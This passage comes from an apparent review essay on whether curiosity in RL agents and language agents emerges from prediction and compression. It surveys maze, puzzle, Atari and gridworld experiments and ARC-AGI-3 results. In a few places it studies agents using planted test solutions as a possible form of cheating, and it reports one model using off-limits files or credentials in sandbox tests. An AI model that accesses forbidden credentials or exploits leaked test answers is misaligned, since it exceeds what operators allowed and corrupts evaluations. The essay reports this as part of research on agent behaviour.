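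The agent also ignores much of what it could learn on the way to the goal. Bastankhah and colleagues compared it with an agent that received RND's novelty bonus as well as a reward for reaching the goal. In one version of the four-room maze, a room contained an extra coordinate that changed at random, like a noisy TV. In another, both agents could move freely along an extra dimension that was irrelevant to the goal. The table gives the share of all cells that each agent visited in 300,000 steps.

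| Maze | RND | Single-goal contrastive RL |
|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 82% | 90% |
| With a random coordinate in one room | 91% | 36% |
| With an extra dimension that the agent controls | 65% | 40% |

The RND agent spent two to four times as long in the noisy room as the single-goal agent. Avoiding that room helps an agent with a task, but the advantage was small. Adding the noise reduced success by about 8% for the single-goal agent and about 11% for the RND agent. The two agents also used different RL algorithms, which may account for part of the difference.

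The extra dimension is more revealing because an agent could have learned exactly how it worked. The single-goal agent left 60% of that space unvisited because going there did not help it reach its goal. This fits the weak claim, that limited agents which predict well will often behave curiously. But it is evidence against the strong claim, at least for this algorithm, because the agent shows no sign of valuing what it learns for its own sake. Given the closed box that takes a little effort to open, the agent would open it only if the inside looked like its goal.

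### Planning with vectors on a sphere

A single-goal agent can still fail when the goal is many stages away. *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (Park, Son and colleagues, October 2026) extended the approach. Its agent learned to build towers of up to eight cubes in simulation without rewards, demonstrations or a sequence of easier goals. It built the eight-cube tower by applying forces directly to the cubes, and with a simulated gripper it learned to stack five. Agents with ICM or RND bonuses never completed the eight-cube tower in a billion steps.

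C-Slerp fixes all vectors at length 1, so they lie on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere. It then places waypoints between the vectors of the current state and the goal. In the simplest case, the waypoints are evenly spaced along the shortest arc, so if the two vectors are 90 degrees apart, two waypoints go at 30 and 60 degrees. The policy aims for the farthest waypoint that the critic scores as reachable, and C-Slerp replans every ten steps.

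Evenly spaced points on an arc do not account for the direction of time. The product of two states' vectors is the same in either order, even though knocking a tower down is much easier than building it. C-Slerp therefore also learns a rotation that represents the typical change from a state to a later one, and applies it once for each stage of the plan. The program also uses this rotation to estimate how many stages the goal needs. The agent did not learn the tasks Park and colleagues tested when they left the rotation out, and it made little progress on the eight-cube tower when they fixed the number of waypoints in advance.

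Most of these experiments trained the agent on goals in varying positions, but Park and colleagues also ran the single-goal test. A simulated four-legged robot always had to reach the same goal, the farthest point of a maze. C-Slerp succeeded more often than the other five methods, only two of which succeeded at all. One of those two was ordinary contrastive RL, which explores without a planner.

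C-Slerp gets its waypoints from the predictive vectors without training another network to choose them. But it also uses a hand-designed planner, rule for choosing a waypoint and replanning schedule, so better prediction alone doesn't explain its success. The experiments measure how often the agent succeeds, not how widely it explores, and they don't test whether visited states lose their resemblance to the goal as they do in the simpler algorithm.

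Park and colleagues also varied the length of the vectors, a comparison the lookup-table experiment left out. On the eight-cube tower, agents succeeded only with vectors of at least 256 numbers. Deeper networks generally helped too. If tighter compression made agents explore better, shorter vectors should have had some advantage on a task where the goal is so hard to find, but they had none in these tests.

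## Language models as a test of prediction at scale

The agents in the earlier cases mostly learned small worlds with small networks. If curiosity comes from having to predict a large world with limited computation, a language model is a natural place to look for it. It first learns to predict the next piece of text across much of what people have written, which amounts to compressing that text. The model has far too few parameters to memorise all the text, and only a fixed amount of computation for each prediction.

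But the model's predictions don't affect which text it receives next during training. The training program supplies text in an order the developers choose, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to shorten that text's code length. Training therefore never rewards the model for steering towards an informative document. In this respect, the model resembles Schmidhuber's compressor without the curiosity reward.

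A language model could learn to imitate investigation without having any reason of its own to investigate. Its training text can include detective stories, laboratory notes and programmers' accounts of debugging, and predicting these well means predicting what a curious person would do next. Developers then train the model further, often with RL, and connect it to tools so that it can act as an agent. If the agent investigates, the habit may come from the original text, the later training or instructions in its prompt.

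### Solutions in plain sight

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents follow up useful things they were not looking for. They planted a complete solution to each task in the agent's environment. For Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software faults to fix, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. For AppWorld, where agents manage things like email and calendars by typing commands, the researchers added a command whose help text stated that it "returns the complete solution to this task".

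An agent counted as finding the solution if the file name or help text appeared in the output of one of its commands, and as using the solution if the agent opened, ran or called it. The table gives the range across three models: gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a fine-tuned version of Command A Reasoning.

| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent found the solution | Runs in which it used the solution |
|---|---|---|
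| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6.3% |

On AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b saw the help text in 97.5% of runs but called the command that showed the solutions in only 0.5%. Its success rate was 43.1% with the solutions available and 40.5% without them. On Terminal-Bench, where it used the solutions more often, its success rate rose from 44.5% without them to 55.9% with them.

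The Terminal-Bench figures overstate how much the agents investigate unprompted, because the prompt told them to look into every file they discovered. With a plain prompt, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in only 23% of runs.

An agent doesn't need a curiosity drive to open such a file, since the contents would help with its task. Yet these agents, which were good at predicting text, usually did not investigate. The results therefore count against even the weak claim that limited agents which predict well will often behave curiously.

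### Effort, tools and narrow training

The model gpt-oss-120b has three levels of reasoning effort, which control how much it reasons in writing before it acts. On Terminal-Bench, it used the solution in 11% of runs at low effort, 28% at medium and 37% at high. Even among the runs in which it found the solution, the share that used it rose from 18% to 46%. On SWE-Bench, use rose from under 1% to 17%, while on AppWorld it stayed near zero. More computation made the agent investigate more, as Binz and Schulz's larger bandit agents explored more than their smaller ones.

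Engländer and colleagues also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are. Changing it had almost no effect on how often the agent used the solutions.

Extra tools made agents less likely to investigate. With only a command line, gpt-oss-120b used the planted solutions on SWE-Bench in 17.4% of runs under one agent program and 16.0% under another. When the researchers added a tool for editing files, the rates fell to 11.3% and 8.4%. They suspect that an agent with an editor goes straight to editing instead of examining its surroundings. The editor also helped agents fix more faults, with or without planted solutions. Engländer and colleagues' conclusion that the most curious configurations also perform best on the ordinary benchmarks is therefore true of the prompts they tried but not of the tools.

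To study narrow training, they fine-tuned Command A Reasoning on about 20,000 turns of either AppWorld tasks or a broader range of command-line tasks. On AppWorld, the narrowly trained model solved more tasks at the first attempt (44% compared with 35%) but used the planted solution less often (in 3.7% of runs compared with 6.3%). Over ten attempts, it used the planted solution at least once on 27% of tasks, compared with 42% for the broadly trained model. The broadly trained model had also solved slightly more tasks by then, 69% compared with about 66%. Narrow training seems to have improved one routine and made the agent less likely to depart from it.

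Practice in the same domain doesn't always have this effect. On SWE-Bench, a model trained to repair software used the planted solutions more often than the model trained on command-line tasks (21% against 15%), though the software model's result comes from a single training run.

Engländer and colleagues suspect that the cause is the way agents learn. In the expert runs that an agent imitates, each tool's output nearly always fits the expert's plan, so the agent learns to fetch what it expects and gets no practice noticing anything else. They tried three ways to provide that practice, including runs in which files disappeared and later came back, but none made agents use the solutions more often.

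### Ignoring the answer or refusing to cheat

An agent might also avoid a solution because using it looks like cheating. A file of answers in a test environment resembles a leaked exam paper, and developers try to train models not to exploit such shortcuts.

Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7 read what the agents wrote after they found a solution and didn't use it. It found no agent that suspected a trap. On SWE-Bench, more than 96% of these runs contained no mention of the solution. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b mentioned the solution without following it up in 45% of these runs and expressed a preference for its own approach in another 5%. The researchers gave GLM-4.7 no category for reluctance to cheat, so some of these runs could be cases of it.

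Renaming the solution file gives better evidence against this reading. When the file was called README.md, gpt-oss-120b opened it in 37.5% of Terminal-Bench runs, almost exactly as often as it used solution.sh. The name README.md doesn't suggest cheating, and agents routinely open such files. Reluctance to cheat also doesn't easily explain why agents used the solutions more when they reasoned more.

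Other results fit both readings. When the agent found the file and the researchers reminded it to consider whether anything it had seen was relevant, use of the file rose from 37% to 53%. When they told it to find the file and run it, use rose to 95%. The agent may have overlooked the file until it got the message, or it may have taken the message as permission.

Reluctance to cheat is a more plausible explanation on AppWorld, where the help text openly offered the answer. It may also matter more in newer models. Claude Mythos 5 used off-limits files or credentials in 39% of tests, while Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

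### Learning to use a failed attempt

Training can make language agents explore more without a curiosity bonus. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, took meta-RL, which had worked in small tasks, and applied it to Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. Their method, LaMer, gives the model up to three attempts at the same task. After a failure, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong, and it can read both the reflection and the record of the attempt when it tries again. During training, an action in attempt n receives credit for

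G = gₙ + Σ γ^(m−n) × gₘ

where gₙ is the reward still to come in that attempt, gₘ is the reward from a later attempt m, and the sum runs over all later attempts. The researchers usually set the discount γ to 0.6. An action in the first attempt therefore receives 0.6 of the reward for success in the second, or 0.36 of the reward for success in the third. If γ were 0, only the current attempt would count, as in ordinary RL.

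The researchers tested LaMer on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place; MineSweeper, where the player locates hidden mines; and Webshop, a simulated online shop. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on the first attempt and within three attempts. The RL figures are for GiGPO, the best of the four ordinary methods they tried.

| Task | Attempts | Model before training | Ordinary RL | LaMer |
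|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 1 | 6.8 | 41.6 | 42.4 |
| Sokoban | 3 | 12.9 | 44.1 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 1 | 4.5 | 52.0 | 44.1 |
| MineSweeper | 3 | 8.6 | 55.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 1 | 1.4 | 73.4 | 67.8 |
| Webshop | 3 | 2.3 | 75.2 | 89.1 |

Within three attempts, LaMer's lead over ordinary RL was about 12 percentage points on Sokoban, 19 on MineSweeper and 14 on Webshop. (The paper's abstract has the last two figures the wrong way round.)

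On MineSweeper, LaMer's agent solved 44.1% of tasks at the first attempt, another 22.3% at the second and another 8.0% at the third. The agent trained with ordinary RL solved 52.0% at the first attempt, but only another 2.9% and 0.2% at the next two. If success is the only reward, LaMer's objective gives its own agent 44.1 + 0.6 × 22.3 + 0.36 × 8.0 = 60.4 points and the other agent 52.0 + 0.6 × 2.9 + 0.36 × 0.2 = 53.8. An objective that counted only the first attempt would score the ordinary RL agent higher.

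The benefit also carried over to new tasks. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, Jiang and colleagues left two kinds of chore out of training. LaMer completed 81% of one kind and 50% of the other, compared with 58% and 36% for ordinary RL.

LaMer's agents clearly learned to use failed attempts, but the evidence that they seek information is weaker. Sokoban shows the player the whole board, so the improvement there probably comes from correcting bad plans rather than uncovering hidden facts. Jiang and colleagues also found that LaMer's agents varied their actions more across runs than agents trained with ordinary RL. But the model varied its actions most before any training, when it also solved the fewest tasks, so variety by itself is a poor sign of useful exploration.

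The agents did better still with a compressed memory that kept only their reflections and dropped the full record of earlier attempts. Success within three attempts rose from 74.4% to 80.5% on MineSweeper and from 89.1% to 92.8% on Webshop, with little change on Sokoban. But this compression did not arise by itself, because the researchers prompted the model to write the reflections and rewarded it when the next attempt went well.

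### Building a curiosity reward from predictions

A language model can also improve at a task without changing its weights when its context (the text it has in front of it) contains more examples or observations. Researchers call this in-context learning. A program can use it to measure learning progress with little computation, by comparing the model's predictions with and without an observation in the context instead of retraining the model.

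Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, examined whether rewards of this kind would measure information gain. They assumed an ideal in-context learner, whose predictions match those of perfect Bayesian reasoning. For such a learner, they proved that

E[−log₂ p(s|h)] = I(s; θ|h) + H(s|h, θ)

Here s is the next observation, h is the history, and θ stands for the unknown facts about how this environment works. The left side is the average prediction error in bits. On the right, I is the information gain about θ, and H is the noise that would remain even for someone who knew θ.

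Lamps A and B from the active-inference example both have an average prediction error of 1 bit. If θ is the location of the prize, lamp A's bit consists of 0.53 bits of information about θ and 0.47 bits of noise, while lamp B's is all noise. A prediction-error bonus is the same for both lamps, which is why it leads to the noisy TV problem.

Schmidhuber's alternative, learning progress, compares the model's predictions of an observation before and after it learns from that observation. This is difficult with an in-context learner. After an agent walks from one room into another, for example, the learner predicts what will happen from the new room, and in general a program can't make it predict the previous step again with its updated beliefs.

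Elmoznino and colleagues therefore propose a reward based on later predictions. The program hides the observation s and measures how much worse the learner predicts the rest of the run:

r = Σ [log₂ p(later observation | history with s) − log₂ p(later observation | history without s)]

The sum runs over all later observations. In general, this reward is also not quite equal to information gain. Knowing which room the agent is in helps the learner predict the next room even if it has learned nothing new about the building, which makes the reward too large. Other errors make the reward too small, because later observations would have taught the learner some things anyway.

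They also prove that no formula of this type works in general. For any reward calculated from finitely many of the learner's predictions, there is an environment in which the average reward differs from the information gain. The theorem concerns worlds that contain some randomness and in which one moment affects the next, but a coin illustrates the idea. Suppose Ann is certain that a coin is fair, and Ben thinks it is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. Both predict heads with a probability of 50%, but Ann learns nothing from the first toss, while Ben gains 1 bit of information because he learns which coin it is. We could tell them apart by also asking how likely a second head would be after a first, since Ann would say 50% and Ben 100%. But other pairs of beliefs would agree on both predictions and still differ in information gain, because a finite set of predictions reveals only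 certain averages of a belief, and information gain depends on the whole belief.

The theorem rules out an exact general measure, but an approximate one may still be useful. Measurement is also easier when actions do not change the environment, as in a series of separate experiments, because each result then depends only on the current action and the fixed facts. In this case, the reward based on later predictions approaches information gain as the number of later observations grows. A program can also calculate learning progress, because it can get the learner's prediction for repeating the same action. On average, information gain lies between these two rewards.

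Elmoznino and colleagues tested this with small networks they had trained as in-context learners for each task. In a version of Mastermind, an agent had to work out a secret row of colours from the feedback on its guesses. Policies trained on prediction error, learning progress or the new reward all did about as well as a policy trained on the task itself. In a noisy version, the program replaced one colour in each game with a random colour before giving feedback. The policy trained on prediction error then did worse than random guessing, while those trained on learning progress and the new reward still did well.

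So a good in-context learner can supply most of what a curiosity reward needs, at least for tasks like these. But in these experiments the learner was trained on random actions and did not choose any itself. A separate policy sought information because the researchers had turned the learner's predictions into a reward. The method may also be less accurate with large language models, which Elmoznino and colleagues say are often poorly calibrated compared with the ideal learner.

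### Sampling or investigating

Amayuelas and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, argue that current language agents sample possibilities at random and do not investigate them. They illustrate the difference with two agents that study a new material. One generates a variety of hypotheses, tests them in no particular order and adds the failures to its context. The other keeps several rival hypotheses, predicts what each candidate experiment would show under each hypothesis, and runs the most informative experiment. Only the second agent meets their four requirements for curiosity: predicting, updating, acting in order to learn, and retaining the improvement. For open-ended research, they also require the agent to choose what to investigate.

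Many methods that researchers describe as exploration only change how outputs are sampled from a fixed model, such as by raising the temperature or by generating many answers and keeping the best. Engländer and colleagues' experiments support distinguishing these methods from exploration, since a higher temperature did not make agents more likely to use the planted solutions.

A lasting memory is not enough either. Voyager, an agent that builds a library of skills as program code, has no component that scores its predictions about the environment, so it cannot choose actions to improve them. Amayuelas and colleagues think WorldLLM meets all four requirements. It keeps hypotheses about its environment in ordinary language, revises them after each set of observations, and chooses actions using a curiosity reward, which worked best when based on prediction error. As in the video-game experiments,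 the designers had to supply that reward.

One reply is that in-context learning is already compression progress. As an agent's context fills with observations, the model predicts the environment better and needs fewer bits to encode what happens next. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this can satisfy the requirements to predict and to update, but argue that the agent still does not choose its actions to improve its predictions, and that it loses the improvement when the observations drop out of its context.

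In their answer about actions, they identify the same gap that Schmidhuber filled with a reward. Their answer about memory is less convincing, because someone who carefully investigated a strange machine and forgot it the next day would still have been curious at the time.

Amayuelas and colleagues also claim more than their own standard of evidence allows. They say that when the relevant computation may be hidden inside a network, the right conclusion is that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, not that it is absent. This caution should apply to many language agents, because a trained model could estimate internally which action would be most informative. The agents that Wu and colleagues trained on task reward behaved much as if they did this.

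For these cases, Amayuelas and colleagues propose four behavioural tests:

- The agent predicts the result of an action before taking it, and the experimenter scores the prediction.
- After some observations, the agent predicts new results better, and improves more than a control agent that did not receive them.
- When two actions are about equally useful for the task, the agent prefers the more informative one. The preference disappears when the experimenter removes the internal signal that rewards learning.
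- The agent's predictions stay accurate when the experimenter clears its context but keeps its stored notes, and get worse when the notes go too.

The choice between equally useful actions resembles the closed-box test, in which opening the box carries a small penalty. An agent that passed would be seeking information beyond what the task required. The rest of the closed-box test is hard to run on a language model, because an experimenter would first have to find an internal signal to remove.

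### Unfamiliar games

The models that Engländer and colleagues tested are well behind the best ones of late 2026. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives a more current picture. The player gets no instructions or stated goal and has to discover the rules by acting. To score each level, the number of actions a capable human needed is divided by the number the model needed, and the result is squared and capped at 100%, so a model that takes ten times as many actions as the human scores 1%.

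The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that every frontier model scored below 1% when the foundation launched the test in March 2026. Learning to predict an enormous amount of text had not made these models efficient explorers. The scoring penalizes wasted actions heavily, so they may have explored and still scored low.

Scores then rose quickly. The July figures in the table come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* and *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

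| Model | Results from (2026) | Standard test | With reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

Much of the difference between the two columns comes from memory. In the standard test, GPT-6 Astra could carry forward only the notes it saved, and its score ranged from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. When it also kept its earlier reasoning, it scored at least 98% at every setting from medium upwards. As in Frozen Lake, agents did better with more memory, and tighter limits did not help them explore.

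GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize also observed that the model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning. The best current models therefore explore efficiently when a game requires it, which supports the weak claim much better than the planted solutions did. Efficient exploration and compact models of the world appeared together, as we would expect if curiosity emerges from compression. But winning these games depends on learning how they work, so a high score can't show that a model values learning for its own sake.

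The scores also don't show that learning to predict text produced the exploration. Anthropic has not explained why Opus 5 did so much better than earlier models. The Decoder notes that the company developed it after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and could have used RL on similar puzzles to reward exploring and discovering rules. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making its first move, but scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. We would expect this pattern if training on similar games had taught Opus 5 what to look for, and a general tendency to investigate would explain it less well.

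## What small test environments can and cannot show

A high score on one kind of game may reflect preparation for that kind of game, as Opus 5's uneven results suggest. The curiosity bonuses for video games had a similar weakness, because researchers developed them largely on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Very small worlds are also a poor test of the claim that curiosity comes from compression, because an agent that can memorise its whole world doesn't need to compress it.

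### One game against sixty

*Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) compared several exploration bonuses. The fuller version of the study, *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, covered 60 Atari games. Every agent used Rainbow, an improved form of Q-learning, and trained on 200 million frames per game, so only the source of exploration differed. The researchers tuned each bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge* and averaged the scores over five runs.

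They tested ICM, RND and two "pseudo-count" bonuses, which estimate how often the agent has seen a picture. Plain counting fails because the same screen rarely appears twice. Instead, a model gives the picture a probability ρ before training on it and ρ′ afterwards. If these probabilities behaved like ordinary counts, N visits out of n would become N + 1 out of n + 1, so

N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

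and the bonus is 1/√N. If the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.03, N is about 2 and the bonus is 0.72. If it rises only to 0.0201, N is about 196 and the bonus is 0.07. The bonus is therefore large when learning from a picture greatly shortens that picture's code length, which makes it a relative of Schmidhuber's compression progress.

The table gives final scores on the seven games that researchers had classed as the hardest to explore. Two agents had no bonus. One was epsilon-greedy, and the other used NoisyNets, which adds random noise to the network's parameters. CTS and PixelCNN are the models used to compute the pseudo-counts.

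| Game | Epsilon-greedy | NoisyNets | RND | ICM | CTS | PixelCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 780 | 2,435 | 5,199 | 2,796 | 5,028 | 4,652 |
| *Gravitar* | 1,999 | 1,338 | 1,246 | 1,333 | 1,442 | 1,338 |
| *Private Eye* | 26,039 | 4,340 | 19,422 | 26,364 | 5,277 | 12,211 |
| *Solaris* | 1,793 | 3,025 | 1,684 | 1,470 | 1,623 | 1,252 |
| *Venture* | 1,592 | 1,646 | 1,555 | 1,556 | 1,356 | 1,537 |
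| *Freeway* | 34 | 34 | 34 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| *Pitfall!* | −5 | −16 | −2 | −36 | −7 | −11 |

Every bonus helped on *Montezuma's Revenge*, but none helped much on the other games on the list. Across all 60 games, RND did better than epsilon-greedy in 25 and worse in 34, often by small margins. NoisyNets did better than epsilon-greedy in 44. Retuning RND and CTS on five other games did not change the overall pattern. Training for a billion frames did not help on the hard games, except for RND on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

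The learning algorithm seems to explain much of the difference from earlier results. PPO had scored 0 on *Venture* and 105 on *Private Eye* without a bonus, whereas Rainbow with epsilon-greedy scored 1,592 and 26,039. The researchers suggest that Rainbow needs a bonus less because it stores past experience and replays surprising moments more often. An agent that finds a rare reward by chance can then learn from it many times without reaching it again.

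The comparison put RND at some disadvantage. As Ali Taïga and colleagues acknowledge, they used its bonus without the other techniques that had been critical to its original score, and the original agent had also trained for about ten times as long. The *Private Eye* averages are also unstable. The PixelCNN agent's average fell from 26,765 at the halfway point to 12,211 at the end. But the main finding doesn't depend on one game. On most Atari games, a good learner that took some random actions did as well without a curiosity bonus, whereas anyone who had tested only on *Montezuma's Revenge* would have concluded that agents need one to explore well.

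### New maps in every episode

*Montezuma's Revenge* also has the same rooms every time. Later benchmarks, including MiniGrid (a set of grid worlds) and MiniHack (small tasks built from the dungeon game *NetHack*), generate a new map for each episode. In these worlds, it matters whether a bonus is based on visits over the agent's lifetime or only within the current episode.

Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023), in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, tested lifetime and episodic bonuses in MultiRoom, a MiniHack task in which an agent crosses six rooms with lava walls. The agent gets a reward only at the exit, and touching the lava ends the episode. The lifetime bonus was 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to a location across all training episodes. The episodic bonus was 1 for the first visit to a location in an episode and 0 for later visits in that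 episode. Agents without a bonus earned almost no reward.

| Task | Number of maps | What the bonus counts | Lifetime bonus | Episodic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom | 1 | Locations | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| MultiRoom | 3 | Locations | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| MultiRoom | 5 | Locations | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| MultiRoom | 10 | Locations | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| MultiRoom | Unlimited | Locations | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Corridors | 1 | Locations | 0.96 | 0.10 |
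| MultiRoom | Unlimited | Messages | 0.99 | 0.59 |

With many maps, the agent soon uses up the lifetime bonus for every pair of coordinates, even though the same coordinates lead somewhere different on the next map. The episodic bonus avoids this problem because it resets every episode, but it fails in Corridors, where the agent may have to try several dead ends. If an episode is long enough to explore only one of ten corridors, each corridor brings the same episodic bonus, so the agent has no reason to switch and finds the right one only a tenth of the time. With a lifetime bonus, the reward runs out in the corridors the agent has tried, so it moves on to the others.

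In the last row, however, the bonus counted the game's text messages instead of locations, and the lifetime version worked even with unlimited maps. A message such as "It's a wall" means the same thing on every map, unlike a pair of coordinates. Whether a lifetime bonus works therefore depends on what the bonus counts as well as the number of maps. Henaff and colleagues got more reliable results by multiplying the two kinds of bonus, and one such combination set a record across 16 MiniHack tasks.

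### Worlds that fit in memory

These benchmarks can mislead researchers about which bonus works. A more basic problem is that small environments may not test whether limited computation produces curiosity, because the agent may already have all the computation it needs.

A grid of 20 by 20 squares in which the agent can face four ways and take three actions has 1,600 states and 4,800 state-action pairs. Specifying one of 1,600 outcomes takes about 10.6 bits, so a complete table of what every action does takes about 51,000 bits. A small network with 100,000 parameters of 32 bits each can store 3.2 million bits, over 60 times as much. Networks don't use their storage perfectly, but this one would have to discard little, if any, of the table.

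Leung's *Learning in a Small/Big World* makes the same distinction in economic theory. A world is small if its number of states is far smaller than the learner's memory, and big otherwise. Leung proves that the best way to learn in a small world is almost the same as ideal Bayesian reasoning. In a big world it can be very different, and apparent errors, such as ignoring correlations or staying overconfident, can be optimal. If this also holds for exploration, how an agent should explore a small gridworld is a poor guide to how it should explore a big world.

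Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's "big world hypothesis", which *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes, is that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. Such an agent could not represent the best policy even with unlimited data, and Javed and Sutton think real agents are usually in this position. In a talk that Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023) summarises, Javed argued that algorithms that work well when the network is larger than the problem can fail when it is smaller.

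Faster computers may not close the gap between an agent's capacity and the complexity of its world. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* gives two reasons. More computation lets an agent sense the world in finer detail, and it also makes the other agents in that world more complex. An agent in a world too big for it to model fully has to keep choosing what to remember and what to forget. People expect compression to produce curiosity under these conditions, but most gridworlds don't create them.

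### Building a big world on a small computer

A world can be big for an agent without containing much code. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, define an agent's capacity as the amount of information that its internal state carries about its history. They propose two tests of whether a world is big:

- More capacity always helps substantially. The lowest possible prediction error falls in proportion to 1/cᵏ, where c is capacity and k is a positive constant. If k is 1, ten times the capacity cuts the error to a tenth.
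- The best agent with limited capacity never stops learning, because it always has something new to take in at the cost of something old.

Common tests of continual learning make an agent keep learning because the task changes, not because the agent is limited. In Permuted MNIST, a network has to recognise handwritten digits while the benchmark periodically shuffles the pixels in a new way. Even an agent with perfect memory would have to learn each new shuffle.

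Kumar and colleagues suggest Rule 110 instead, the row of cells that Herrmann and Schmidhuber also used, because its simple update rule can carry out any computation. An agent sees only some of the cells and must predict what they will do next. The error of their trained networks fell roughly as a power of network depth, as the first test requires. Because the agent only watches, this world can test compression but not whether compression leads an agent to explore.

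Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, object to limits imposed by hand, which they call ad hoc. They point out that a cap on an agent's information is hard to measure and prevents researchers from studying what happens as agents grow. They instead treat the agent as part of the environment, like a finite patch of cells in an endless Game of Life. The environment is larger than any such patch, so the agent is always bounded.

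They then define "interactivity", the difference between two code lengths:

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)

K is the length of the shortest program that outputs the behaviour, which includes both what the agent observes and what it does. Dull behaviour scores low on interactivity because both terms are small, and random behaviour scores low because the past does not help to predict it. Nobody can compute K in general, so in practice a program compares the squared errors of two predictors over the same future steps, one frozen and one that keeps learning. If the frozen predictor's errors add up to 10 and the learning predictor's add up to 4, interactivity is 6. This measure is close to learning progress, and it is zero in both the dark room and the noise room.

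Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent that seeks interactivity does worse if it stops learning, and that its highest achievable interactivity grows with its capacity. The agent's capacity is limited because it is part of a larger world, but the proof assumes that a designer has already given it the goal of seeking interactivity. The researchers expect that using interactivity as an intrinsic reward would encourage directed exploration, but they have not tested this.

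In one experiment, an agent observed only its own actions and had to keep producing sequences that a predictor could follow only if it kept learning. Policies built from deep linear networks settled into a slowly changing wave and sustained their interactivity, the measure of how well they did this. Policies with ReLU units, which are commonly used and can represent curved relationships, collapsed into actions without predictable structure. Adding layers to the linear networks raised interactivity a great deal, even though a stack of linear layers can represent only what a single layer can, because the extra layers let the network change faster. Parameter count is therefore an unreliable measure of how limited an agent is.

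### The same drives with a learned model

World size also depends on how the agent perceives its world. Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025), in *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, found that the same environment can be far harder when an agent receives pictures than when it receives a short list of numbers. Standard measures of difficulty don't capture this difference, and they predicted the performance of deep networks poorly. One such measure, the diameter, is the average number of steps an agent needs to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect, which is the same whether the agent sees pixels or coordinates.

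In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) studied exploration by giving two kinds of agent the same three drives (novelty, information gain and empowerment) in MiniGrid worlds. The tabular agent knew its position and direction and counted what each action led to. The other agent, based on the Dreamer system, had to learn its own description of the world from images. In the main world, lava killed the agent and ice made it slip at random.

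Among tabular agents, the one rewarded for information gain explored most thoroughly over 10,000 steps, but it also died many times because it kept testing the ice and sliding into the lava. The agent rewarded for empowerment stayed where it started. Adding the two rewards gave the best ratio of places discovered to deaths.

The drives led to different behavior when agents learned their own descriptions of the world. The Dreamer agent that sought novelty had less varied observations and actions than the other agents. Its description of the world kept changing as it learned, so familiar places continued to count as new. The empowerment agent now explored its whole starting room but still did not leave it. In worlds where walls moved at random, rewarding information gain kept the agent near its starting point, where it watched the walls.

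That last result could have come from the learned model or from the reward formula, which also changed. The tabular agent's reward was the expected change in its model of what an action does, which shrinks as the counts grow. The Dreamer agent's reward was the gap between its prediction of the next state and its belief after seeing it. If a wall is equally likely to appear in any of four places, that gap is 2 bits every time, however well the agent knows the odds. Mantiuk and colleagues call both rewards information gain, but the second behaves like a prediction-error bonus when the environment is noisy. The agents also calculated empowerment differently, and the Dreamer agents trained for a million steps. The experiments show that a result from a tabular agent may not carry over to one that learns its own description, but they don't isolate the description as the reason.

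### Recurring confounds

Several faults recur in experiments on exploration, and any of them can make an agent look more or less curious than it is:

- Researchers judge exploration by reward. In one of Mantiuk and colleagues' worlds, the agent that sought information saw very varied pictures but seldom reached the goal. By reward it explored badly and by variety it explored well, and neither measure shows whether it learned anything. A greedy bandit player has the opposite problem, scoring well without seeking information.
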